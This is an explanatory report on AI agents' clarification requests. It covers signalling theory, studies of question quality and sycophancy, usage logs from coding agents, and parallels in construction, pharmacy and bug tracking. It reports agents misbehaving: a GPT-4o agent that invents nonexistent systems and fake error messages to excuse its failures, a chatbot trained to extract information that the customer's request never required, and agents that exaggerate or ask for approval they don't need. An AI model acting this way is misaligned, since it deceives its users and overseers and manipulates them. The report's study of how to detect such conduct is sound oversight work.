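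Suppose the agent gives each question a priority between 0 and 1. The true importance of the gap, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The overseer wants to give the gap attention equal to ω, while the agent wants ω + *b*, because extra attention brings it extra approval. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the attention given and the attention it wants. If *b* is 0.12 and the overseer takes the numbers literally, the agent will report a gap of importance 0.5 as 0.62. The overseer learns to subtract something and the agent adds more to compensate, until the overseer can no longer work out the gap's exact importance from the reported number.

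Broad categories can survive this. For this version of the model, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest possible number of categories as

*N*(*b*) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. When *b* is 0.01, the agent can distinguish seven levels of importance. When *b* is 0.12, it can distinguish only two, "minor" for gaps below 0.26 and "serious" for the rest. The overseer responds with the average for the category, 0.13 or 0.63. An agent with a gap right on the boundary wants 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by using the wrong label. Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one category is left and the label is useless.

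Hasani Balyani and colleagues then had eight language models play the sender, and they revealed much more than the theory predicts. The models usually stated the true value plus *b*, so a receiver who knew *b* could work out the truth. When *b* was 0.12, their messages averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), excluding one model that often ignored the required format. The best categories the theory allows would score 0.18. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when a prompt gave them the number of categories, the four reasoning models stated a correct category in 20–99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore hide information by using categories, but they rarely did so unprompted.

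This is fairly good news for an overseer. If an agent inflated every priority by the same amount, its questions would still be in the right order, although comparing its priorities with those of a model that inflated less would be misleading. But nobody trained these models to win the game, and an agent that earned approval for its questions over thousands of training runs might learn to play it better.

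### What a cost adds and removes

A penalty for asking can make questions more credible if agents that need an answer gain more from asking than agents that don't. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for a wrong report. An agent with a 20% chance of error gains 2 points on average from an answer that prevents the error. Another agent has no doubts but would gain 0.5 points from its manager's approval by asking. Without a penalty, both ask. With a penalty of 1 point per question, only the agent with doubts asks, so the overseer has more reason to believe that a logged question reflects real doubt.

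The same penalty also stops an agent with a 5% chance of error from asking, because an answer is worth only 0.5 to it. If approval were worth 3, a penalty of 1 would remove some sincere questions but none of the sycophantic ones, which would make the log less reliable.

A better penalty would fall mainly on insincere questions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a penalty that grows as the message departs from the truth. Random audits can create such a penalty. When it is very high, messages come close to the truth. When it is lower, senders still exaggerate, and those near the top of the scale all make the same claims. Kartik contrasts this penalty with "burned money", a loss that is the same whatever the sender knows. Burned money can also make messages informative if senders can choose to burn enough of it, but an agent that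 faces a fixed penalty per question cannot choose the amount.

Suppose the overseer audits one question in ten and deducts 20 for each needless one. The agent then loses an average of 2 for each needless question it asks, more than the 0.5 it gains from approval. If the auditors wrongly reject a tenth of the sincere questions they check, the agent loses an average of only 0.2 for each sincere question, so the agent with a 5% chance of error still asks. The auditors would also have to accept questions about matters that nobody has decided yet.

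No experiment seems to have tested whether limiting or penalizing questions makes a strategic agent's questions more credible. With ordinary agents, these measures remove useful questions along with poor ones, but they raise the average quality. When Zhang and colleagues allowed one to three questions per customer-service task, the average rated value of a question rose from 63.5 to 69.4 out of 100.

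### Questions that win approval

An agent could benefit from asking a needless question, because people check work less carefully after answering one. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with an AI assistant whose replies the researchers had prepared. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a budget.

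| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations that drew a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |

Participants who answered questions were also more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They were more likely to miss faults in matters the questions had covered, accepting 60% of recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. However, the recommendations matched the preferences these participants had just stated, so some of the extra acceptance may come from the better fit rather than from the questions.

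Training that rewarded an agent for accepted work could therefore encourage it to ask for approval it doesn't need, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether any model does this. Their results also matter to an overseer who uses managers' corrections to find silent guesses, because a manager who has just answered a question about ranking may not notice that the agent guessed the reporting period.

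No study appears to have measured sycophancy in clarification requests. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as moving towards a cue from the user, such as a stated opinion, and sacrificing independent judgement. This definition is hard to apply to an agent that asks "Is revenue right?" before the manager has expressed any view. In the construction task in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, human builders often asked "like that?" or "is this right?", but the language models didn't. The builders may simply have been checking their work.

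### Blame, delay and steering

A question can shift responsibility because the answer goes on record, and building contractors can use formal queries this way to support a later claim. It isn't clear whether AI agents ever ask questions either to shift blame or to put off work. The nearest evidence is about excuses. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), GPT-4o played a bank employee who had to help customers but couldn't do what they asked. As the researchers removed its honest ways of replying, the agent began to blame nonexistent systems, such as a slow "hand-off" to a billing module, in six of eight long conversations. In an earlier informal test, it produced fake error messages until the user backed off, then carried on as normal.

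The agent invented no such obstacles in 360 turns in which it could still reply honestly. In the harder conditions, the instructions also allowed it to offer plausible explanations, so they partly prompted the excuses. The experiment tested one older model and didn't examine clarification requests. It shows that a model can blame its failure on something external, but a blame-shifting question would involve more than that.

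Steering is easier to look for because it can show in a question's wording. *SparkMe* (2026) used a language model to rate how leading two AI interviewers' questions were. Both interviewers averaged between 2.9 and 3 on a scale where 3 was best, and only five questions received the lowest rating. One of them began, "It's interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you." But these interviewers had no report to write, so no answer would have made their work easier. An overseer could test an agent that has a task to finish by varying the order and description of the options and checking whether managers' choices change.

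### Questions that serve the company

Training can also teach an agent to ask for information that the user's request doesn't require. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a customer-service chatbot to do this in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*. In their example, a customer of a commodity exchange asks why the price of iron ore is rising. The chatbot replies, then asks whether the customer has been following inventory levels, because the company could use the answer in its pricing.

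A small model decides at each turn whether to ask, and a larger one writes the reply. In training, the small model received a reward when the customer supplied the information and a penalty when the customer refused or ignored the question. It was also rewarded for backing off after a refusal and heavily penalized for staying passive turn after turn.

When GPT-4o Mini wrote its replies to 1,200 simulated customers, the trained chatbot obtained the information in 87% of conversations, and customers rejected or ignored 25% of its questions. A version that was only prompted to seek the information obtained it in 86% of conversations, but customers rejected or ignored half its questions. An ordinary chatbot never obtained the information. Six human participants also preferred the trained chatbot to the prompted versions. The simulated customers always knew what the company wanted to find out,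 which real customers often won't.

None of these questions indicates a gap in the customer's request. The agent that writes the sales report might also ask, "Do you expect any of these customers to leave this quarter?", because head office wants a forecast. Training made such questions fit the conversation better, so an overseer might not recognise them by reading the log. However, the chatbot's decision to ask is a separate yes-or-no signal, which a developer could store with each question so that the overseer could leave such questions out of the count.

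The experiment also shows what can happen when an agent pursues a reward for asking. The small model normally learned from sample conversations before it received any rewards. When the researchers skipped that stage, the chatbot became more aggressive. Customers rejected or ignored 64% of one set of questions, up from 35%, though the chatbot still obtained the information in 81% of conversations. Satisfaction fell from 3.8 to 3.1 out of 5.

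### Questions an agent keeps to itself

Many models ask too few clarifying questions. When *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested this, models scored 24% on average and 12 older ones scored below 10%, although the newest models at the time scored 62–81%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which ten models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations, and another on which agents tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them.

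An agent might behave this way because it wants to look competent, because it didn't notice the gap, or because its training never rewarded asking questions. In the runs where Claude wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway, Elfeki and colleagues could rule out a failure to notice the problem, but not the other two explanations. There appears to be no direct evidence that models withhold questions to look competent.

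### Needless questions without a motive

A sincere agent can still ask needlessly because it overestimates its own chance of error. If it puts that chance at 30% when the true figure is 1%, the asking rule will often lead it to ask. Training can also make asking a habit, as may have happened when Sun and colleagues stopped scoring question quality.

The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open models a range of tasks and the sentence "Some actions need approval." In 278 of 1,920 runs, the agents requested approval for something that didn't need it. When Chu replaced the sentence with one stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request required approval, runs with a needless request fell to 112, while runs with a necessary one barely changed, from 1,030 to 1,015. These were requests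 for permission, but an instruction such as "check anything unclear with the manager" might produce needless clarification requests too.

An agent's own summary of its work can also lead it to ask a needless question. In Chu's tasks, the agent wrote a summary partway through and continued without the rest of its history. One summary listed a request for approval to publish on an internal wiki as the next step, although the agent was free to publish. The agent asked for approval in all four reruns from that summary, but in only one of four after Chu replaced the sentence listing that step with neutral filler. Across the first set of tasks, replacing such sentences cut the share of runs with a request from 98% to 59%, but a planned test on new tasks found no significant effect.

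A needless clarification request doesn't prove that an agent was being strategic, though the manager who receives it may think the agent wants reassurance. The log entry looks the same whether the request came from such a motive, a misjudged risk or a sentence in the agent's notes.

### Testing whether a question is sincere

One way to investigate is to check whether the agent's work changes with the answer. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, turned this idea into a training reward. After the agent has seen the history *h*, asked a question and received the answer *o*, the reward compares how likely its next action is with and without that answer:

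*r* = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [log π(*y*<sub>*k*</sub> | *h*, *o*, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>) − log π(*y*<sub>*k*</sub> | *h*, ∅, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>)].

Here the action consists of *L* pieces of text, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*L*</sub>, and π is the probability the model assigns to each piece given the ones before it. The symbol ∅ means that "No information found" replaces the answer. If the answer "order count" raises the probability of a one-piece action from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the answer doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. Agents trained with this reward and a task score did 14–16% better than agents trained with similar methods without this reward.

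Kong and colleagues tried the measure as a reward, not as a test of motives. To test motives, an overseer could restart a run from the moment of the question, supply a different answer and compare the reports. This is only a proposal, though Chu's reruns use much the same technique. The overseer should choose regions where the top customer by revenue differs from the top customer by order count, and repeat each version several times because agents vary from run to run. If the ranking never follows the answer, the agent didn't use what it asked for. If the ranking does follow the answer, the agent may still have asked in order to win approval or shift blame, since an agent with those motives could also obey the manager.

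Researchers have checked whether agents ask questions when the answer is already available, but they did so to measure question quality. Pu and colleagues flagged questions that repeated earlier ones or concerned something already stated in the task. Zhang and colleagues gave questions a lower value if the agent already had the answer or could look it up. In another proposed version of the test, an overseer could learn more about the cause by leaving the ranking rule in the data dictionary for half the runs and copying it into the template for the rest. If the questions stop when the rule is in the template, the agent was probably failing to find it. If they continue, the agent may be misreading the rule, asking out of habit or seeking approval.

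A more direct test of motive, also only a proposal, would change what the agent is told about who reads the log. In one group of runs, the instructions would say that only the regional manager sees its questions. In another, they would say that the head of sales operations also reads the questions and compares agents by how much help they need. The gap, the manager and the burden of answering would stay the same, so an agent that only wanted a correct report would have little reason to change how often it asked. If it asked less when it expected the comparison, it might be withholding questions to look competent.

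Pu and colleagues' experiment with busy and available users doesn't answer this, because it varied how disruptive a question would be. The test would also need a control group whose instructions contain an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for asking clarifying questions dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. Without the control, an overseer could mistake a reaction to added text for concern about who was reading.

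## Logs from agents in use

The largest published study of agents' questions in everyday use appears to be Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. It shows when an agent asks questions during real work, and roughly why. Unlike tests with deliberately incomplete tasks, it can't measure gap recall, because nobody planted gaps in the tasks.

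Anthropic compared simple and complex tasks across 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, according to the study's list of main findings as reproduced in Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users about 9%. Interruptions also rose with complexity, so Claude Code probably asked questions in more than 10% of turns on the hardest tasks.

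Agents may ask more questions on complex tasks even when people specify those tasks just as clearly. Writing a compiler involves far more decisions than changing one line of code, so there are more points at which the agent can lack information, however careful the request. A wrong guess can also waste more work, which makes a question more worthwhile under the asking rule. People may write vaguer requests for big projects as well, but the comparison doesn't measure how complete each request was. To separate the two effects, researchers would need complete and incomplete versions of tasks at each level of complexity.

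Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features may also affect how often it asks, such as Plan Mode, in which the agent draws up a plan before it changes any code. If a company told all its programmers to use Plan Mode, the number of questions might change even though the tasks were the same. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so agents built on other models may behave differently.

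### Why Claude Code stopped

To find out why Claude Code stopped, Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude read each pause or interruption along with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons. The researchers merged some groups by hand and edited their names. They could not read the underlying sessions because of privacy rules, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was therefore explaining its own questions, and if it tended to describe needless questions as useful, the researchers might not have noticed.

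| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Does it point to a specification gap? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Only under a broad definition |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | No, this is a request for access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | No, this is a request for permission |

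Under the narrowest definition, 13% of stops count as signs of a gap in the specification. Including every stop for a choice between approaches raises the figure to 48%, and adding stops for diagnostic information raises it to 69%. Two overseers using different definitions could therefore get counts from the same log that differ by a factor of five.

Most of that difference depends on the choices between approaches. The template has a gap if the agent has to ask whether to rank customers by revenue or by order count. But if it asks whether to use a spreadsheet formula or a short program, the manager gets the same report either way and may not care. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.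 A question about what to do is therefore more likely to need the requester's answer. Anthropic's guidance on trustworthy agents similarly separates gaps that an agent can fill by research from "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle".

The table doesn't show how many of the choices were about what to do, but if half were, about 30% of all stops would point to a gap in the specification. Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool may also inflate the largest group. It attaches options to every question, so a question about a vague request can look like a choice between approaches.

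An agent might also ask for diagnostic information, such as the error that appears when someone runs a program. This isn't a clarification request in the usual sense, because the answer describes the program rather than what the person wants. But if fault reports regularly arrive without the error message, adding a field for it to the form would prevent many of these questions. Repeated requests for the same password could likewise indicate a missing step in how the company sets up its agents. An overseer would do better to count each kind of request separately than to set a permanent rule about which kinds indicate gaps.

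### A public log with fewer questions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a log that other researchers can read. By September 2026, the log held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, whose developers had chosen to record their work with coding agents. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the figures on questions and interruptions come from those sessions.

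| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent stops to ask for clarification | 3.0–3.2% |
| The user interrupts the agent | 3.5–5.2% |
| The user pushes back after the agent finishes | About 46% |

The ranges cover sessions in which the agent wrote all, some or none of the code the developer kept. In this log, people interrupted the agent more often than it asked them questions, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Baumann and colleagues call the low question rate surprising.

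Part of the difference may come from what each team counted. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted calls to AskUserQuestion, while Anthropic had Claude interpret each stop, which could also catch questions in plain text. The users also differ. Those in *SWE-chat* are early adopters of a recording tool who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. Finding out how much each difference matters would require applying both methods to the same sessions. Companies shouldn't assume that Claude Code asking in 3% of turns, or in 10%, is normal for their own work.

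Agents also asked questions more often when the user wanted them to write or change code (6.8% of turns) than when the user wanted an explanation or a test (2.7%). New code leaves more choices open, so this difference, like the rise with complexity, is not evidence of careless instructions.

The overall rates of questions, interruptions and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare one month with the next. However, an overseer would be looking for changes in individual tasks, and a stable average can hide these when they go in opposite directions.

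The log also leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced, because the recording tool never publishes them. It may therefore be missing some of the worst misunderstandings, including cases where a question at the start would have helped most.

### What interruptions and corrections add

When an agent makes a silent guess, the person may notice and step in. Anthropic's sample gives the most common reasons for interruptions:

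- The user provided missing technical context or a correction (32%).
- Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).
- The user had enough help to continue alone (7%).
- The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing (7%).
- The user changed the requirements (5%).

Only the first and last of these are plausible signs of a gap, and both are ambiguous. If a manager interrupts to say "rank by revenue", the template probably lacked that rule. If the manager says "I already told you to rank by revenue", the agent ignored the instruction. A changed requirement may mean that the manager hadn't thought about the ranking at the start, and an early question might have helped. It may also mean that head office changed its policy that morning, which the agent couldn't have learned by asking earlier.

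*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often corrections come from gaps. The study covers 20,574 real sessions, 5,785 of them from an early release of *SWE-chat*. A language model searched for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

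The model attributed 15% of the episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36% to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In another 27%, the conversation didn't show the cause. Even if all of those came from gaps in the instructions, such gaps would account for only about 42% of the episodes. An overseer who treated every correction as a fault in the instructions would therefore be wrong about more than half of them.

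The results are clearer for the 27% of episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those, the instruction had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. A log of corrections would include cases like this, where the agent guessed without asking.

These causes are rough judgements. The model's labels for causes matched the experts' agreed answers 72% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other only 65% of the time. The study also can't include guesses that developers fixed by hand without complaining. Some developers complained about too many questions, because agents kept asking for confirmation after being told not to.

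Problems tended to recur within a project. When a session had at least one problem, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. A fault in the project's standing instructions that persisted until someone fixed it could explain this pattern, but so could a difficult project or a demanding developer.

The number of corrections also depends on the agent. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns *SWE-chat* sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, the differences in corrections between agents came mainly from the agents themselves. The benchmark counts corrections separately from new requirements, neutral questions and routine checks, and gives less weight to nudges, such as a sceptical question, than to outright corrections.

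Interruptions also depend on who is watching. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more than newer users do, but they also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Nobody will interrupt a run left unwatched overnight, even if the agent guesses badly.

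Showing people a plan may reveal more of these guesses. In *SWE-chat*, presenting a finished plan accounted for only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A wrong assumption may be easier to spot in a short plan than in hundreds of lines of code. The company could store people's objections to plans with the agent's questions.

### What agent products record

Many companies wouldn't get a useful log of clarification requests from their agents' default settings. The coding agents Claude Code and Cline can both export activity records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Anthropic's documentation and Cline's *OpenTelemetry Events Reference* show that the two agents record different things when they ask a question.

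| What the overseer needs | Claude Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| That the agent asked | The name of the tool, by default | An event when the user picks an option or ignores them all |
| The wording of the question | Only if the company turns on tool details | Not among the listed details |
| The answer | Not in the record of the tool call | The position of the chosen option, but not its text |

With tool details turned on, Claude Code cuts any value longer than 512 characters and limits the whole log entry to about 4,000. A short question like "How should I rank customers?" fits, but one with long descriptions of its options might be cut off. Questions the agent asks in plain text appear in its response, which Claude Code hides in the logs by default. Permission decisions have their own event type, so they are easier to exclude from a count of clarification requests.

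The user's answer is harder to get. Claude Code has a setting that records the output of some tools, but AskUserQuestion isn't one of them. A company could instead export full copies of what Claude Code sends to the model, since these include the conversation so far, but it would then also store the rest of the conversation, including any confidential material.

Cline's records protect privacy better but reveal less about the task. If managers kept ignoring "Revenue" and "Order count" and typing something else, the overseer could tell from the listed details that the agent's suggestions were wrong, but not what the agent had asked or what the managers wanted.

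Full transcripts would solve much of this. Companies with an Enterprise plan can retrieve them for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Claude Code also saves transcripts on the user's computer, but by default it deletes those older than 30 days. A company that searched these saved transcripts for the forty questions about "top customers" from the past eight weeks would have lost nearly half of them.

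Claude Code lets administrators attach their own labels to every record. Anthropic suggests using them for teams and cost centres, but a company that ran each template in its own session could also label the records with the template's name. The company would still have to compare the runs in its own monitoring software, because Claude Code exports only the raw events.

### Whether anyone has rewritten instructions

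No organisation appears to have published an account of rewriting its task specifications because of a log of agents' questions. Tang, Chen and colleagues propose running their analysis continuously on live sessions to give developers feedback, but they haven't tested whether the feedback leads developers to write better instructions.

The closest thing to an established practice is advice from VirtusLab, a software consultancy. Its *Agent Autonomy Score* tells companies to measure the share of tasks that agents finish without human help, find the most common type of intervention and fix its main cause. It names clarifying questions at the start of a task as the most common reason for a low score, and recommends spending five minutes on a fuller description that answers them in advance. It says this often raises the score by 15–20 points.

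This is close to what the head of sales operations would do with the "top customers" template. VirtusLab suggests aiming to go from 55% to 62% in a month, but a company could also get there by switching to an agent that guesses, so it would have to check whether the reports were right.

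## Workplaces where people's questions are recorded

Builders, pharmacists and programmers recorded their questions long before AI agents existed. Researchers have searched some of these records for faults in plans, prescriptions and bug reports, which is close to what an overseer would do with a log of an agent's clarification requests. But people have reputations, legal duties and memories that affect what they ask.

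### Building plans

When a drawing is unclear, a contractor can send the client or designer a request for information, a formal question that goes on file with its answer. Tadt, Hanna and Whited (2012), in *Best Practices from WisDOT Mega and ARRA Projects*, studied 1,684 of these requests from two Wisconsin highway projects with contracts totaling $857 million.

The state's existing log was hard to learn from because most requests had no code for the reason they were made, and on one project two thirds lacked even a label for the type of construction. The researchers therefore read each question with its answer, since the reason was often clearer from the answer. They recorded the type of work, the reason for asking and whether the request was justified, then did the same for 265 requests from a highway project in Nevada.

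| Reason for the request | Marquette Interchange, Wisconsin | I-94, Wisconsin | I-580, Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete plans or specifications | 20.8% | 27.0% | 11.2% |
| Clarification of the design | 18.0% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
| Change to the design | 9.4% | 11.4% | 23.8% |
| Coordination of design or construction | 23.5% | 22.1% | 26.6% |

If only the first row counts as a fault in the plans, such faults account for 21–27% of the Wisconsin requests. Adding clarifications raises the share to 39–45%, but some of those questions were unnecessary. At the Marquette Interchange, the researchers judged 26% of clarification requests unjustified, compared with 8% of requests about incomplete plans. A request was unjustified if, for example, the contract documents already contained the answer.

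Across all reasons, 12–17% of each project's requests were unjustified. A justified request could also concern an unexpected pipe in the ground or a cheaper material, so it doesn't follow that question precision was 83–88%.

Tadt and colleagues sorted the requests about incomplete plans again, this time by subject, which gave the most useful result for an overseer. At the Marquette Interchange, 67% of these requests concerned dimensions or steel reinforcement. On I-94, 86% concerned dimensions, drawing details or elevations. They concluded that the plans had needed more review of these details, and that designers of similar projects could use this knowledge. They didn't test whether more review led to fewer requests on a later project.

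The counts also depend on the type of work. So many of the Marquette Interchange's requests concerned reinforcement because the project had more concrete bridges. An overseer would likewise expect more questions about ranking from a department that produces more rankings. Even within the Marquette project, the four contracts ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 requests per million dollars.

Larger records take too long to read this way. *Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects* (2019) covers 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand with more than a million pieces of correspondence. Afzal and Wong, in *Unlocking Insights*, used an algorithm that finds recurring topics in the text of requests, so that project teams could look for root causes.

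Contractors asked most of their questions early. On average, they had sent 8% of their requests before the client told them to start work and 54% by the time the client had paid a quarter of the contract price. A client who reads the log promptly can therefore still correct drawings for later stages. The low share before the start resembles *HIL-BENCH*, where Claude asked about few database gaps until it could explore the database. Contractors may also have less reason to study every detail before work begins.

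About 17% of requests led to a change in the contract, though the share varied widely between contracts. A change can bring the contractor more work and more pay, so contractors may have a financial reason to ask. But Tadt and colleagues chose projects that were on time and within budget, and the finished ones had ended without legal claims, so their data can't show how often contractors ask in order to support a claim.

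Some requests in the data did serve the contractor in other ways. The design-change category includes proposals to make the contractor's work easier or to correct the contractor's own building errors. In Nevada it was the largest category, and 27% of the requests in it were unjustified. An AI agent has no contract to renegotiate, but it might ask to do an easier version of its task.

### When questions count against the person asking

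According to *Request for Information*, the journal version of the Wisconsin study, people in construction often treat a large number of requests as a sign that a project is going badly. Tadt and colleagues mention a university building in Wisconsin whose managers aimed for fewer than 500 requests in total. The researchers also recommend keeping unjustified requests below 12% and sending the contractor a monthly report on its unjustified requests.

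These measures could save everyone time, but a contractor who expects a bad mark for a needless question has a reason to hold back a question that might not be needed. The study doesn't measure how many good questions would go unasked as a result. In the training experiment by Sun and colleagues, a penalty removed many of an agent's good questions along with the poor ones. An agent may carry the habit of not asking into every task, whereas a contractor can weigh a bad mark against the risk of building the wrong thing.

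Other questions never reach the log because someone on the site answers them first. Tadt and colleagues recommend that crew members ask their foreman, who writes a request for a supervisor to review before it goes to the project manager. This removes some needless questions, but small gaps can go unrecorded when the foreman fills them from experience. If a company had one agent answer other agents' questions, it would need to record those exchanges to avoid missing such gaps.

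People also remember the answers. A foreman who learns how to read an unclear symbol while working on the first bridge probably won't ask again on the second. An agent that has no memory of earlier runs may ask the same question every week. Forty questions from an agent could therefore reflect the same gap as one question from a foreman, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

### Prescriptions

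A pharmacist who finds a prescription unclear can contact the doctor who wrote it. Åstrand, Montelius and colleagues (2009) used these contacts in *Assessment of ePrescription quality* to compare electronic prescriptions with other kinds. For three weeks, trained observers sat with the pharmacists who made the calls at three Swedish mail-order pharmacies.

Pharmacists contacted the doctor, or tried to, about 2.0% of new electronic prescriptions and 1.2% of other new ones. The difference came mainly from the directions for taking the medicine, which led to 48 contacts about electronic prescriptions and 4 about the others. Åstrand and colleagues suspected that the software sometimes expanded doctors' shorthand, such as "1t3d" for one tablet three times a day, in ways the doctors hadn't expected.

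An overseer could compare two versions of a template in the same way. The number of questions would show only which version produced more, but their types could suggest what to fix. Assigning the versions at random would help, because the groups being compared may otherwise differ in more than the version they used. Doctors who adopted electronic prescriptions early, for example, may have been less careful than others.

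*Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists' Clarification Calls* (Phillips, Shea and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite difference in Newfoundland, Canada, where pharmacists called to clarify 1.33% of handwritten prescriptions and 0.66% of computer-written ones. Patients brought in the computer-written prescriptions on paper, or doctors faxed them. Illegible handwriting accounted for 48 of the 195 reasons for calls about handwritten prescriptions and none of the 41 for computer-written ones. Missing information remained a problem with both.

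The computer-written share is an estimate by the pharmacists, so the comparison is rough. The differences between pharmacies were much larger:

| Pharmacy | New prescriptions | Share that led to a call |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,539 | 2.44% |
| B | 1,980 | 3.08% |
| C | 11,473 | 0.56% |
| D | 2,050 | 0.63% |

Pharmacy B called more than five times as often as pharmacy C. Its prescriptions may have had more problems, or its pharmacists may have been more willing to call. With AI models, an overseer can distinguish between such explanations by giving two models the same tasks, but researchers could not practically send every patient to two pharmacies.

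Pharmacists also fix prescriptions without calling anyone. In Sweden, they edited the directions for taking medicines far more often than you would guess from the number of contacts. In Newfoundland, they are allowed to fill in missing information themselves in some cases, such as when they can see the patient's earlier prescriptions. If the rules gave them more freedom, calls would fall even if doctors wrote no better prescriptions. Similarly, a company that let its agents make more assumptions would log fewer requests even if its task specifications were no better.

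Pharmacists make these unrecorded repairs even though they have strong reasons to ask. Swedish pharmacists must check every prescription for completeness and correctness, and a mistake can injure a patient. An AI agent has no legal duty of its own and can't lose a licence. If pharmacists fix many unclear texts without leaving a record of a question, an overseer has little reason to expect a complete record of questions from agents.

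A call doesn't always mean that the prescription was unclear. In Sweden, 97 of the 348 reasons for contact were that a medicine was out of stock or withdrawn from sale. Similarly, an agent may ask what to do when a database is offline, even though nothing is wrong with the template.

When Swedish pharmacists reached the doctor, the doctor accepted their suggestion unchanged 78% of the time and with modifications another 12%. Some suggestions were replacements for unavailable medicines, so acceptance doesn't always mean the pharmacist had guessed what the doctor originally intended. An agent could also record its preferred answer with each question. If managers nearly always confirmed that answer, the overseer could add it to the template.

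The Canadian study also describes a correction that fixes only one case. A pharmacist complained of getting "the same mistakes over and over again" because doctors reprinted old prescriptions every three months. The pharmacy had corrected the prescription each time it dispensed the medicine, but nobody had corrected the doctor's record. The "top customers" template has the same problem.

### Bug reports

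A bug report, often written by a user, describes a fault in a program, and developers depend on it to reproduce and fix the fault. In *Information Needs in Bug Reports*, Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010) randomly sampled 300 reports each from Eclipse, a programming tool, and Mozilla, which makes a web browser. They found 947 questions in the reports and sorted them into eight categories.

Missing information accounted for 15.1% of the questions and clarification for 12.0%. The rest were about matters such as the cause of the fault, how best to correct it or the progress of the work. Even in conversations about faulty software, only about a quarter of the questions were directly about something unclear or missing in what people had reported.

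Extra fields on the report form could prevent some of these gaps. Of the 143 questions about missing information, 51 were about the version of the program, the operating system or other installed software, and 32 were requests for error logs or similar output. Such fields would help less with the 28 clarification questions that developers asked because they didn't understand the report.

Sorting the questions into categories involves some judgement. When three researchers sorted the same 100 questions, their agreement was 0.655 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to identify the large categories, but a monthly change of one or two percentage points might not be meaningful.

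About a third of the questions never got an answer. In the Mozilla project, half of those addressed to users went unanswered, compared with 28% of those addressed to developers. An overseer can still learn from an unanswered question what a report lacked, though not the missing detail itself. Some questions also became irrelevant as the discussion moved on, so a user's silence doesn't prove the gap remained.

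In one case, developers asked the user six questions and got no reply. Months later, a developer guessed that the problem had been resolved and closed the report. An agent that continues after a timeout makes a similar guess, but it may do so within minutes and then base the rest of its work on that guess.

The biggest difference between developers and agents is that a developer who can't reproduce a fault usually has to ask for the missing information, wait or give up. An agent that hasn't been told how to rank customers in a sales report can rank them by revenue and still produce a plausible document. Agents' logs are therefore likely to be more complete for tasks where a missing detail, such as a file name, prevents the agent from continuing than for tasks where almost any choice produces a result.

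### Tasks for online crowds

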